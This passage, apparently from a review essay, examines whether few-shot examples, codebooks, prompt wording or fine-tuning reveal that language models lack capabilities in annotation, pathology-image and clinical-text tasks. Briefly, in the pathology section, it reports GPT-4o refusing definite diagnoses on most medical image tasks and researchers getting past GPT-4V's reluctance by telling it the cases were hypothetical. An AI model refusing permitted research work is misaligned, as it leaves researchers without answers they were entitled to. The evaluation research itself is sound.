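That explains why the definitions added little, but not why the examples helped so much. If GPT 5.4 already shared the annotators' concept of a promise, 21 examples should not have raised its accuracy by 14 points. It seems more likely that the annotators distinguished promises from empty talk in a way the written definitions didn't convey. The reasoning results also suggest that the definitions led the model away from what the annotators actually did. With one line about the categories, GPT 5.4 reached 82.7% when it reasoned,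 but adding the written codebook brought it back down to 73.0%.

Two other explanations are possible. The promise codebook had more examples per category than the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of the task. Çelebi and Penczynski also didn't shuffle the labels, so part of the examples' effect may have been to change how readily the model answered "promise".

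Codebooks leave out part of what annotators know. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit for the results of European summits, share it, shift blame or just describe what happened. Coders trained over several rounds reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa), while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A model's errors when given the same text are therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task.

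Tai and Li reviewed the errors that Llama 3.3 70B made with this codebook and found conflicting rules. One passage treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. After they rewrote the clause, the same model's F1 for shared credit on new statements rose from 0.589 to 0.653. Rewriting the codebook can't fix every error. In a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, they found nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses under different labels, and no instruction could reproduce those labels.

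The economics experiment counted only items on which both annotators agreed, which excluded most such cases. On the promise task, the annotators' alpha was only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements, so the excluded items were probably numerous and hard. For the two strategic-thinking tasks, the annotators earned money for agreeing with each other and, before a second round, learned where they had disagreed. The 84% accuracy therefore applies only to the items that remained, not to everything the players wrote. The messages were also easier to classify than most social science texts, since players who follow fixed rules use a narrow vocabulary. Çelebi and Penczynski call this a best case for codebook prompts.

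### When category names outweigh the codebook

Written codebooks helped less with political material. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used codebooks for protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the policies in party manifestos. They scored the models by weighted F1, an average in which larger categories count for more. When Llama 3.3 70B received the codebook instead of just the category names, its score rose from 0.591 to 0.704 on political violence and from 0.443 to 0.485 on manifestos, but fell slightly on protests, from 0.664 to 0.652.

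One reason is that a model can already infer roughly what to look for from names such as "rally" and "assassination". To test whether models used the definitions, Mishra and colleagues attached each one to a different label, so that the description of a rally might appear under "march". A model that followed the prompt would call a rally a march. On the protest reports, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56% of the time. On manifestos, it followed the new definitions only 3% of the time. In a smaller test on protests, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed them 24.5% of the time.

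This is an odd instruction, and a human coder might also hesitate to call a rally a march. But the result suggests why definitions mattered so much for classifying strategic thinking, where the labels were bare numbers with no familiar meaning for the model to rely on.

Examples helped much more than definitions on political violence and manifestos, but the gain doesn't reveal hidden expertise in the model. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues searched thousands of labelled texts and put the 8 to 20 most similar in the prompt. Mistral's score with the codebook rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on political violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on manifestos. Choosing the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, recovered 74–93% of the gain.

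Most of the improvement therefore came from examples that nearly contained the answer. The model contributed mainly when the neighbouring examples disagreed. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison, so they can't have been helping the model recognise a task it already knew how to do. The economics results are less open to this objection because every message in the voting game came with the same 13 examples, but nobody ran the vote comparison on those results to check.

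Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the test with the definitions switched. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 points, but the models did not consistently get better at following the definitions. Fine-tuning also improved the ordinary scores, so a higher score after training can mean that the model has learned the annotators' past decisions without learning to apply their written rules.

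### Psychological constructs: the best wording nearly replaces examples

Prompts that draw on the same codebook can still differ greatly in what they convey. The researchers behind *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* wrote several versions of each part of their codebooks and combined them at random into 50 prompts per category. They looked for gratitude in Reddit posts, and for negative core beliefs and positive meaning making (finding some benefit in a bad experience) in young women's writing about their lives. After choosing the best and worst prompts on one set of texts, they scored them on another. GPT-5.4's F1 scores were:

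| Category | Worst wording, zero-shot | Worst wording, few-shot | Best wording, zero-shot | Best wording, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Positive meaning making | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Negative core beliefs | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In every row, the best prompt without examples did about as well as the worst prompt with them. For negative core beliefs, examples added 26 points to the worst prompt and only 3 to the best, a pattern similar to the one in the voting game. The score of 0.55 therefore understated what GPT-5.4 could do, since a different zero-shot prompt raised it to 0.83.

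The scores in the few-shot columns somewhat overstate how much examples help, because the researchers tried 50 sets of 4 to 10 examples for each prompt and kept the best. Many of the other sets lowered the score, so someone who picked a single set by hand could easily have concluded that examples don't help.

Much of the difference between wordings probably comes from how readily the model answers "yes". One instruction said that negative statements about particular individuals, or about "some people", don't count as core beliefs. Prompts that included it had precision 0.11 higher and recall 0.13 lower on average. Of the 71 components tested, only three raised both precision and recall, each by 0.01. The best prompt mainly balanced missed cases and false alarms better. That balance depended partly on unwritten conventions. For instance, the coders answered "no" when writers described a belief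 they no longer held, which the researchers discovered only by reading the labelled texts.

The effect of extra reasoning again depended on the instructions. Asking GPT-5.4 to explain what it noticed before answering raised the best zero-shot prompt's score for negative core beliefs from 0.83 to 0.89 and lowered the worst prompt's from 0.55 to 0.51. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. But when the researchers added sample reasoning to the examples in the worst prompt, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.45, below the 0.55 it had scored with no examples.

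### Survey answers: what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning beat every prompt in a test on German survey answers, which at first suggests that the model lacked a capability. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 5,072 short answers about why people take part in a survey into 22 categories, such as "interest", "incentive" and "help science". Two survey researchers had coded the answers with close agreement (a kappa of 0.91), so the human benchmark was high. The few-shot prompt had one example per category. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Mistral NeMo.

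Examples raised macro-F1 by 0.18 for both Llama and Mistral. For GPT-4o they barely mattered: macro-F1 stayed at around 0.7 under all three kinds of prompt, with 0.71 for few-shot. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 4,048 labelled answers and tested it on the remaining 1,024, where its macro-F1 was 0.87. Most of the improvement came from two catch-all categories:

| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | "No reason" answers found | "Other" answers found |
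|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81% | 0.76 | 134 of 359 | 5 of 255 |
| Zero-shot with definitions | 79% | 0.75 | 36 of 359 | 16 of 255 |
| Few-shot | 80% | 0.75 | 50 of 359 | 29 of 255 |
| Fine-tuned | 95% | 0.94 | 63 of 72 | 34 of 51 |

The coders used "no reason" for replies such as "don't know", "xxx" or a blank. GPT-4o often returned no category at all for these. It takes no expertise to see that "xxx" gives no reason, so here the training seems to have taught a convention and the habit of always choosing a category. "Other" is harder, because a coder has to know what each of the remaining categories covers before deciding that none fits. One example per category can't show what a category covers as well as thousands of labelled answers can.

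Poor instructions don't seem to explain all of this. GPT-4o found even fewer "no reason" answers when the prompt included definitions, although these described the catch-all categories. von der Heyde and colleagues suggest telling the model more firmly that it must always assign exactly one category, but they didn't test this. The results also don't show that the task needs much prior knowledge. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, learned most of what it needed to imitate the coders from about 5,000 labelled answers alone, with a median F1 across categories of 0.83. On the same data, the best prompt without fine-tuning reached 0.72 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 0.88.

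### Mathematics tasks: the guide was already in the prompt

In the remaining case, the zero-shot prompt included the full definitions, so the models did not have to guess the categories. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, asked two AI tools how much thinking school mathematics tasks demand of pupils. They attached the Task Analysis Guide, a one-page framework from teacher training with four categories: memorisation, procedures without connections to concepts, procedures with connections to concepts, and "doing mathematics", which means working out a solution without being given a method. The few-shot prompt added two classified tasks per category.

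With the guide alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 7 of 12 tasks right, and Coteach, a tool for mathematics teachers, got 6. With examples, Gemini got 8 and Coteach got 9. Twelve tasks are too few to support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that examples improve accuracy more reliably than new versions of a model do. Coteach gained three tasks and lost none, but if gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time. Gemini gained two tasks and lost one. Its answers changed on more tasks than that between two zero-shot rounds seven weeks apart, with three going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The few-shot prompts also presented the guide in a different file format, which may have affected the results.

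The scoring is also unclear, because the prompt asked only whether the demand was high or low, but the results are broken down by all four categories. If "high" or "low" was enough for a correct answer, guessing would get about 6 of 12 right, and Coteach did no better than that when given the complete guide.

Across all rounds, the tools correctly classified 94% of "procedures without connections" tasks but only 33% of "doing mathematics" tasks. Two of the tasks use the same scenario about defective light bulbs. One instructs pupils to "set up a proportion and solve it" and counts as a procedure with connections, while the other leaves the method to them and counts as doing mathematics. To tell them apart, the rater has to notice that the second task lacks this instruction, and two examples per category may not be enough to draw attention to that.

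This could be a real weakness in the tools, since they had the definition and still misapplied it. But the guide also classifies a task as a mere procedure if the method is evident from "prior instruction, experience, or placement of the task". A question about a T-shirt order with a $15 set-up fee and $8 per shirt is a routine exercise for pupils who have just practised linear equations, but a real problem for those who haven't. Neither the definitions nor the examples given to the tools specified which pupils the experts had in mind.

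## Classifying cancer pathology images from a few examples

A codebook can specify that strikes don't count as protests, but the visual differences that pathologists rely on are harder to write down, so example images may convey what definitions can't. Pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. For computer analysis, laboratories scan these slices and researchers cut the scans into small square images called tiles.

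Researchers can check whether the example images supply what a model lacked by taking a small network with no prior training in pathology, training it on the same images, and measuring how well it performs.

### GPT-4V with up to ten images per class

Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, tested GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, in November and December 2023. They used three public collections:

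| Collection | Task | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| MHIST | Tell two kinds of colon polyp apart (hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated adenomas) | 60 |
| PatchCamelyon | Say whether lymph node tissue contains breast cancer | 60 |
| CRC100K | Sort colorectal tissue into eight types, such as tumour, muscle and mucus | 120 |

The test sets were small because OpenAI limited the number of requests. Each contained equal numbers of every class.

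The zero-shot prompt listed the possible labels, asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave some advice about the dataset. The few-shot prompts added one, three, five or ten labelled images of each class, so a ten-shot prompt for a two-class task held 20 examples. Ferber and colleagues chose these images either at random or by similarity to the test image. To measure similarity, they used Phikon, an image model trained on pathology slides that converts each tile into a list of 768 numbers. For each test image, they picked the tiles of each class whose numbers were closest to its own, excluding any they could identify as coming from the same patient.

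The table shows GPT-4V's accuracy in percent:

| Examples per class | MHIST, random | MHIST, similar | PatchCamelyon, random | PatchCamelyon, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 |

The results for similar images depend on far more than 20 labels, because finding the closest polyps of each kind requires searching a large labelled collection. Classifying MHIST images by their nearest neighbours according to Phikon gave an accuracy of about 93%, ten points above GPT-4V's best result.

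In Mishra and colleagues' work on political texts, taking the most common label among similar examples recovered most of the gain. This method can't work here because every prompt held equal numbers of each class. GPT-4V could still have chosen the class whose pictures looked most like the test image. Random examples help less with such matching, but ten per class still raised accuracy by 15 to 17 points.

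### A small network trained on the same images

Ferber and colleagues compared GPT-4V with four small image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each test image, they trained a fresh copy of each network on only the same similar images that GPT-4V had received. With ten images per class, the best network, ViT-Tiny, reached 80.0% on MHIST and 81.7% on PatchCamelyon. GPT-4V scored 3.3 and 6.6 points higher, respectively.

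With 60 test images, those leads amount to two images on MHIST and four on PatchCamelyon. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4V's MHIST score runs from 73.3% to 91.7%, so the lead there could easily be due to chance. Each network trained for only ten passes at one fixed learning rate, and better tuning might have closed the gap. The results support the claim that GPT-4V roughly matched the small networks but are weak evidence that it was better.

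The number of correct answers shows what this means for the inference to presence:

| | MHIST, before | MHIST, after | PatchCamelyon, before | PatchCamelyon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 34 | 50 | 36 | 53 |
| ViT-Tiny | 30 (guessing) | 48 | 30 (guessing) | 49 |

ViT-Tiny gained slightly more from the example images than GPT-4V did. Twenty two-way labels carry at most 20 bits, but the images carry much more information, enough here for a network with no previous training on polyps to improve. GPT-4V's improvement therefore doesn't show that it could already tell the two kinds of polyp apart, because a general ability to compare shapes and textures could have produced it.

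This argument removes a reason to believe that GPT-4V already had the capability, but it doesn't show that GPT-4V lacked it. On PatchCamelyon, GPT-4V without examples correctly labelled all 30 cancerous tiles but also labelled 24 of the 30 healthy ones cancerous. With ten examples per class, it mislabelled only six healthy tiles and missed one cancerous one. A model that already ranked the tiles well, but had far too low a threshold for labelling them cancerous, would improve this way if the examples raised that threshold.

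GPT-4V gave a certainty score with every answer, so comparing its AUROC with and without examples could help show whether it lacked the capability or was poorly elicited. Shuffling the labels on the examples could also help.

### Tissue labels have conventions too

While developing their prompts for CRC100K, Ferber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V almost always labelled a tile "tumour" if it detected any malignant cells, even when it identified most of the cells as lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. It had described the tissue correctly but misapplied the dataset's labelling rules. The researchers added guidelines to the prompt, but in the zero-shot test GPT-4V still labelled all the lymphocyte tiles and 93% of the debris tiles "tumour". It also labelled 87% of the stroma (connective tissue) tiles "muscle".

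GPT-4V's accuracy on most tissue types rose with each increase in the number of similar examples per class, from zero to one, three and five. The gap between GPT-4V and the pathology image models shrank from about 62 points to 18 or 19. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For example, GPT-4V called a tile labelled stroma a tumour because of its misshapen cell nuclei, and 67% of the 500 tiles most similar to it were labelled "tumour". On MHIST, the researchers avoided such disputes by testing only images on which all the pathologists had agreed, which probably also made the task easier.

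### When a network needs more images

If a small network needs many more images than a prompted model to reach the same accuracy, the images in the prompt can't explain the model's whole gain. In *Evaluating the efficacy of few-shot learning for GPT-4Vision in neurodegenerative disease histopathology*, Ono, Dickson and Koga (2024) asked GPT-4V to distinguish three kinds of brain lesion involving the protein tau, which occur in Alzheimer's disease and two rarer disorders. Its accuracy was 40% with no examples, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and 90% with a 20-shot prompt. YOLOv8, a small image network, needed 100-shot training to reach 90%.

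This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4V's earlier visual knowledge contributed to its performance. But that knowledge need not have been about tau lesions. GPT-4V could already recognise the staining method and the organ a sample came from, and a model that understands stained tissue in general has less to learn about a new lesion.

The number of images a network needs also depends on its earlier training. In 2026, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested image models on sarcomas, a group of rare cancers, and on tumours that resemble them. TITAN, a model trained on pathology slides, did well with one labelled slide per diagnosis. With one to eight slides per diagnosis, all the pathology models beat ResNet50, a general image network. A network like TITAN might have needed far fewer images than YOLOv8 in Ono and colleagues' test. Their five-to-one ratio therefore measures GPT-4V's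 advantage over one particular network, and is weak evidence of whether GPT-4V could already recognise the lesions.

### One image per category, with the names hidden

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing large multimodal models for one-shot learning and interpretability*, used only one example per category in eight tasks, including telling artery from nerve tissue, ageing cells from normal ones, and brain scans with tumours from scans without. They put the examples in a grid, labelled only "row 1" and "row 2", and asked which row the test image resembled more. GPT-4o was right nearly 100% of the time. Fourteen image networks trained on the same examples generally did worse. The best of them, SwinTransformer, was almost perfect on the four biology tasks but clearly behind GPT-4o on the four medical ones.

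The networks' failure on the medical tasks suggests that GPT-4o already had useful visual knowledge before it was given the examples. Because the researchers hid the category names, the task didn't require knowledge of what a tumour looks like on a brain scan, only the ability to identify which differences between the two examples mattered. Adding the names had almost no effect. So the result is evidence of a strong general ability to compare images, but only weak evidence of medical expertise.

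The tasks may also have been easy. For brain cancer tissue, the researchers compared samples with at least 90% tumour nuclei against samples with at most 25%, leaving out everything in between. Each task had about 20 test images, which the researchers reused with five different pairs of examples to get 100 predictions.

In another test, GPT-4o first described the differences between the two examples in words. In a new conversation, it then classified the test image using only this description. Accuracy fell only slightly, so a short text could convey what the examples contributed.

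GPT-4o's zero-shot scores are misleading in a different way. It was nearly perfect on the two tissue tasks but refused to give a definite answer on most of the others, and Hou and colleagues counted refusals as errors. A refusal to diagnose a brain scan doesn't show whether the model could have done it. Ferber and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4V, and reduced it by telling the model that the cases were hypothetical.

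### Examples still help newer models, but unevenly

Singhal and Singhal (2025), in *Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context*, gave four models zero or one example per class on six tasks. They also trained a network on each task, with an average of at least 6,000 images per class where enough were available. The table shows Cohen's kappa for GPT-4.1 and the network:

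| Task | GPT-4.1, zero-shot | GPT-4.1, one-shot | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell types | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Bone marrow cell types | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Cell nucleus types | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Bladder tumour cells or not | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Bladder tumour grade | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Cells in an unusual kind of microscopy | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

Blood cells are the best evidence for poor elicitation, since GPT-4.1 agreed well with the labels without any examples and beat the trained network when given one per class. The last row is the weakest evidence for it, because the network's score shows that the images contain the necessary information, but one example per class didn't help GPT-4.1 use it.

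The large gain on bladder tumour grade is less informative than it looks because the images came from only three patients, one for each grade. Both the model and the network could match a test image to the right patient by its colour or staining, without recognising anything about the grade.

Open models given a few examples also remained well short of expert performance in 2026. *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Coresets for Robust Visual In-Context Learning in Histopathology* (Erick, Müller and Kainz, 2026) introduced a new method for choosing the examples. With this method and three-shot prompts, a Qwen model reached 61% on the eight CRC100K tissue types and 65% on MHIST. In 2023, GPT-4V had scored about the same on MHIST with three similar examples per class, although on images that the pathologists all agreed on.

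Examples can also fail to help strong models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on medical images of normal and unusual anatomy. Adding one normal and one unusual example didn't close the performance gap between the two kinds of image. This is weak evidence that the models can't see the abnormality, because the task isn't pathology and one unusual case may be little help in interpreting the next.

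### What current models recognise without examples

Zero-shot performance has improved since GPT-4V. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, asked models for a single diagnosis in each of 459 mouth and jaw cases from textbooks. GPT-4o got 18.7% right, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, got 31.6%. A general pathologist got 28.3% on a fifth of the cases, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that a model has no knowledge of pathology.

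The prompt also named the textbook chapter each case came from, which narrows the choice. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that models can answer many questions in pathology benchmarks from the text alone. Relying on the text can't explain scores on tile tasks where every image comes with the same text.

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested visual knowledge without asking for labels. They showed a model a tile and asked whether it was more similar to a tile of the same tissue from a different slide or a tile of a different tissue from the same slide. On colorectal tissue, Gemini 3 Flash chose the tile of the same tissue 75% of the time, against 72% for the best pathology image model. On one breast cancer dataset, the best general model scored 46% and the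 best pathology model only 23%. Guessing would give 50%, so both matched slides more often than tissues. If such a model is used to choose examples by similarity, it may therefore pick images that share the test image's staining but not its disease.

The wording of a zero-shot prompt also affects accuracy on images. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, tested Google's MedGemma on nine classes of colorectal images from the same family that Ferber and colleagues used. When they asked for the model's three most likely answers, its first choice was right 38% of the time on one set of images and 42% on another. When they asked for a probability for every class and forbade commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer, accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points. In a follow-up test, removing the prohibition raised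 accuracy by about 19 points.

The prohibition contained no information about tissue, so this part of the low score came from poor elicitation. Removing the class descriptions lowered the score by about as much, 17 to 18 points, but those descriptions did contain information about what to look for. Even with the better prompts, MedGemma was wrong more often than right. Switching to the restrictive prompt lowered three other models' scores by only 2 to 5 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

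The leading models of late 2026 can make some of these distinctions very well without examples. Ge and Qiu (2026), in *One state, many questions*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to identify breast tissue tiles containing necrosis (dead tissue). Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.97 and GPT-6 Sol had 0.91. These zero-shot results show that the models can already recognise necrosis, so we don't need to infer that capability from a few-shot gain.

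Classifiers trained on labels still lead on many other tasks. Given a small overview of the slide and six tiles, Opus 5.5 identified the type of cancer 66% of the time, compared with 93% for a trained classifier, although the two did about equally well at judging how actively cells were dividing. Opus 5.5 correctly judged whether a slide contained necrosis only 56% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 66% of the time.

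The tile test shows that Opus 5.5 can recognise necrosis, so that 56% is misleading on its own. A typical slide in the study had about 14,000 tiles, so in many cases the model probably never looked at the dead tissue. Labelled examples of necrosis would do little to fix that.

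## Clinical speech and records, from tasks fixed by examples to tasks that need training

In some clinical tasks, a model judges what a text contains, such as whether a psychiatrist's note mentions hopelessness. In others, it predicts something the text doesn't state, such as whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month. A few examples can show how annotators read a note but are too few to show how often similar patients return to hospital. Four studies of clinical text range from one in which examples seemed to fix nearly everything to one in which only training on labelled notes worked well.

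### Informative words in the speech of people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians measure how much a person can still communicate by asking them to describe a picture and counting the "correct information units", which are words that are intelligible, accurate, relevant to the picture and informative. Fillers, false starts and repetitions don't count. One standard picture shows a cat stuck in a tree. If someone says "um, the cat, the cat is in the car", the rater doesn't count "um", the repeated "the cat" or the inaccurate "car".

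Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, had small open models apply this rule word by word to 16 transcripts. Every prompt defined the rule and described the picture. The few-shot prompts added worked examples from five of the transcripts, and the other eleven served as the test. The table shows the results with one fixed set of examples:

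| Model | F1, zero-shot | F1, with examples | Kappa, zero-shot | Kappa, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.817 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.385 | 0.782 | 0.125 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.549 | 0.776 | 0.134 | 0.220 |

Choosing examples separately for each stretch of text did no better than using the fixed set. Qwen's F1 was somewhat lower, at 0.728, but the researchers found no significant difference for any model.

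The F1 scores, though they look good for examples, don't by themselves support Pittman and colleagues' conclusion that examples made the difference between an unusable method and a usable one. About two-thirds of the words in these transcripts are informative, so a program that marked every word as informative would have an F1 of about 0.80 and a kappa of 0.

About 67 of every 100 words are informative. Llama's precision and recall imply that, with instructions alone, it found about 34 of these and wrongly marked about 9 of the other 33. With examples, it found about 64 but also wrongly marked about 26. The examples made Llama much more likely to call a word informative but no better at telling informative words from uninformative ones, much as with Turkish idioms. Kappa rose for Qwen and Mistral, so some of their gain came from better judgement. Even so, a simple word-counting classifier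 that Pittman and colleagues trained on 924 labelled words reached a kappa of 0.300, higher than any of the prompted models.

These low kappas are weak evidence that the models can't do the task. The researchers cut each transcript into pieces of about 16 words, and a model given only one piece can't detect that a word repeats something from an earlier piece. The human ceiling is also unclear. The two raters' counts per transcript correlated almost perfectly (0.985), but raters can agree on a count while disagreeing about which words belong in it. The paper also describes the zero-shot baseline inconsistently. In one passage the prompt has no worked examples, but in another the instructions shared by all the prompts include one. If the second passage is right, the "zero-shot" prompt contained labelled examples of fillers, repetitions and informative words.

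### Psychiatric concepts in Spanish-language records

A task with rare categories is a better test of whether examples improve judgement, because marking every item is a poor strategy when most of the answers are "no". *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) used notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia, in which two clinicians had marked concepts such as guilt, delusions and poor insight. The researchers asked 11 open models to answer yes or no to whether each of 358 test notes mentioned a concept, one concept at a time. The few-shot prompts also included up to five phrases that the clinicians had marked for that concept. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,477 annotated notes.

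The table gives macro-F1 over the 109 concepts that appeared often enough to score:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small (24B) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
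| Aya-35B | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-nemo (12B) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Aya-8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Examples raised the scores of nine of the eleven models by 0.03 to 0.20. Fine-tuning brought all eleven to at least 0.75, including Aya-8B, which had gained nothing from examples.

Most of the zero-shot errors were false alarms. Aya-8B found 89% of the mentions of an average concept, but only 13% of its "yes" answers were right. The examples were poorly suited to fixing this because they were all phrases that did count. They showed the models how the hospital's clinicians write about low energy, for instance, and F1 for that concept rose by 0.40 on average. But with examples, Mistral-nemo's precision fell from 0.49 to 0.26, while its recall rose from 0.53 to 0.88. Examples of phrases that come close to a concept without counting might have helped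 more, but the researchers didn't try any.

The concepts that gained the most suggest that fine-tuning mostly didn't teach the models psychiatry. F1 for "hypothymia" (low mood), "altered prospection" and two others rose by more than 0.7, although most of these concepts had no more than 15 mentions in the training notes. In the test notes, the phrases that clinicians had marked for these concepts were mostly close to the concept's name, and a model doesn't need clinical training to find the word "hypothymia" in a note. The annotators wanted explicit mentions, but the untrained models were probably answering "yes" whenever a note described something of the sort. A sentence in the prompt might have conveyed much of this labelling convention.

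An older phrase-matching program built from the same hospital's notes supports this reading. It scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covers, better than every prompted model and about as well as the best fine-tuned ones. Much of what the models lacked was therefore the hospital's vocabulary and the annotators' habits, which a list of phrases can capture.

However, the fine-tuned models beat the phrase program on ten concepts, such as altered memory, so phrase lists don't explain all of the results. The models kept most of their accuracy on notes from a second Colombian hospital, where macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Training did little to improve scores on concepts that clinicians express in many different ways, such as obsessions or a poor response to medication. If the models have a real gap in understanding, it is most likely on these concepts, but the training notes also contained few examples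 of them. The models also scored lower on concepts that the annotators agreed on less.

The size of the improvement from few-shot prompting to fine-tuning is also uncertain, because the researchers changed the task as well as the weights. The prompted models answered a yes-or-no question about each concept, while the fine-tuned models read a note once and listed every concept in it, with a supporting phrase for each. Having to cite a phrase may itself prevent false alarms, and the researchers didn't ask the prompted models to do this.

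A low score after training is no better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score before training. Frydman-Gani and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-small on invented notes so that they could publish the model without exposing patients. Another model had written each sentence in the notes around one labelled phrase, but the sentences often mentioned other symptoms that were not labelled. Mistral-small scored 0.49 after fine-tuning on these notes, compared with 0.60 without fine-tuning. When the researchers used the phrase program to fill in the missing labels, the same fine-tuning gave a score of 0.79. The incomplete labels had presumably taught the model to leave out mentions it could already recognise.

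### Checking claims about cancer gene variants

Few-shot prompts helped even less in a task that requires comparing two technical texts. CIViC is a public database of claims about variants of cancer genes, for example that tumours with a certain mutation respond to a certain drug. Each claim cites an article, and expert editors check whether the article supports it. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, gave models a claim and passages from the article, and asked whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough information. The three answers were about equally common, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

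| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best open model, zero-shot | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5, zero-shot | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 74% |
| Small text classifiers, trained on the task | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 89% |

The researchers also gave the open models one, three or six examples, but in most cases this brought no significant improvement. They didn't publish those scores or try examples with Gemini or GPT-4.1.

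The way Reisle and colleagues built the dataset makes it doubtful that these results show a missing capability. More than half of the test claims were not real database entries. To imitate editors' mistakes, the researchers replaced the disease in some true claims with a broader or narrower term and labelled the results "not enough information". They also reversed the meaning of some claims, for instance from sensitivity to resistance, and labelled those "refutes". They made others by randomly combining variants, diseases and drugs from the same article.

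Under these rules, a claim about breast cancer fails if the article studied breast ductal carcinoma, a specific type of it, though an oncologist might well say that the article supports the claim. The experts also disagreed about such cases. They gave the same answer 77.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.65), and 88% of their disagreements were over whether there was enough information. GPT-4.1's 74% is therefore close to the experts' rate of agreement, although the two figures come from different samples and aren't strictly comparable.

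The fine-tuned model's 89% is well above the experts' agreement. The 6,428 labelled pairs probably taught the 8-billion-weight model the rules that generated the labels, rather than making it better than specialists at reading cancer papers. Six examples can't cover those rules, because they include only two for each answer, and each answer applies to several kinds of case. The small text classifiers, which can't follow instructions, came within three points of the fine-tuned model. As with the small image networks in pathology, this suggests that most of what the task required could be learned from the labels.

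The models' explanations point the same way. Experts judged 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations helpful, with at most minor faults, but only 39–45% of those from the two Llama models, one of which was the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had put the small model 15 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on the labels and left it far behind in explaining them. (Few of the training items came with a written explanation, so the model had little to learn from.)

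The rules weren't arbitrary, however. The fine-tuned model had learned the editors' convention, which was useful to them. Reisle and colleagues ran the model on 1,431 real entries and had an expert check the ones it flagged. Of the 245 that could be assessed, 91 needed correction, had already been rejected or were awaiting revision. Among the 66 errors that the researchers classified, the most common kind was a term at the wrong level of detail, as in the breast cancer example.

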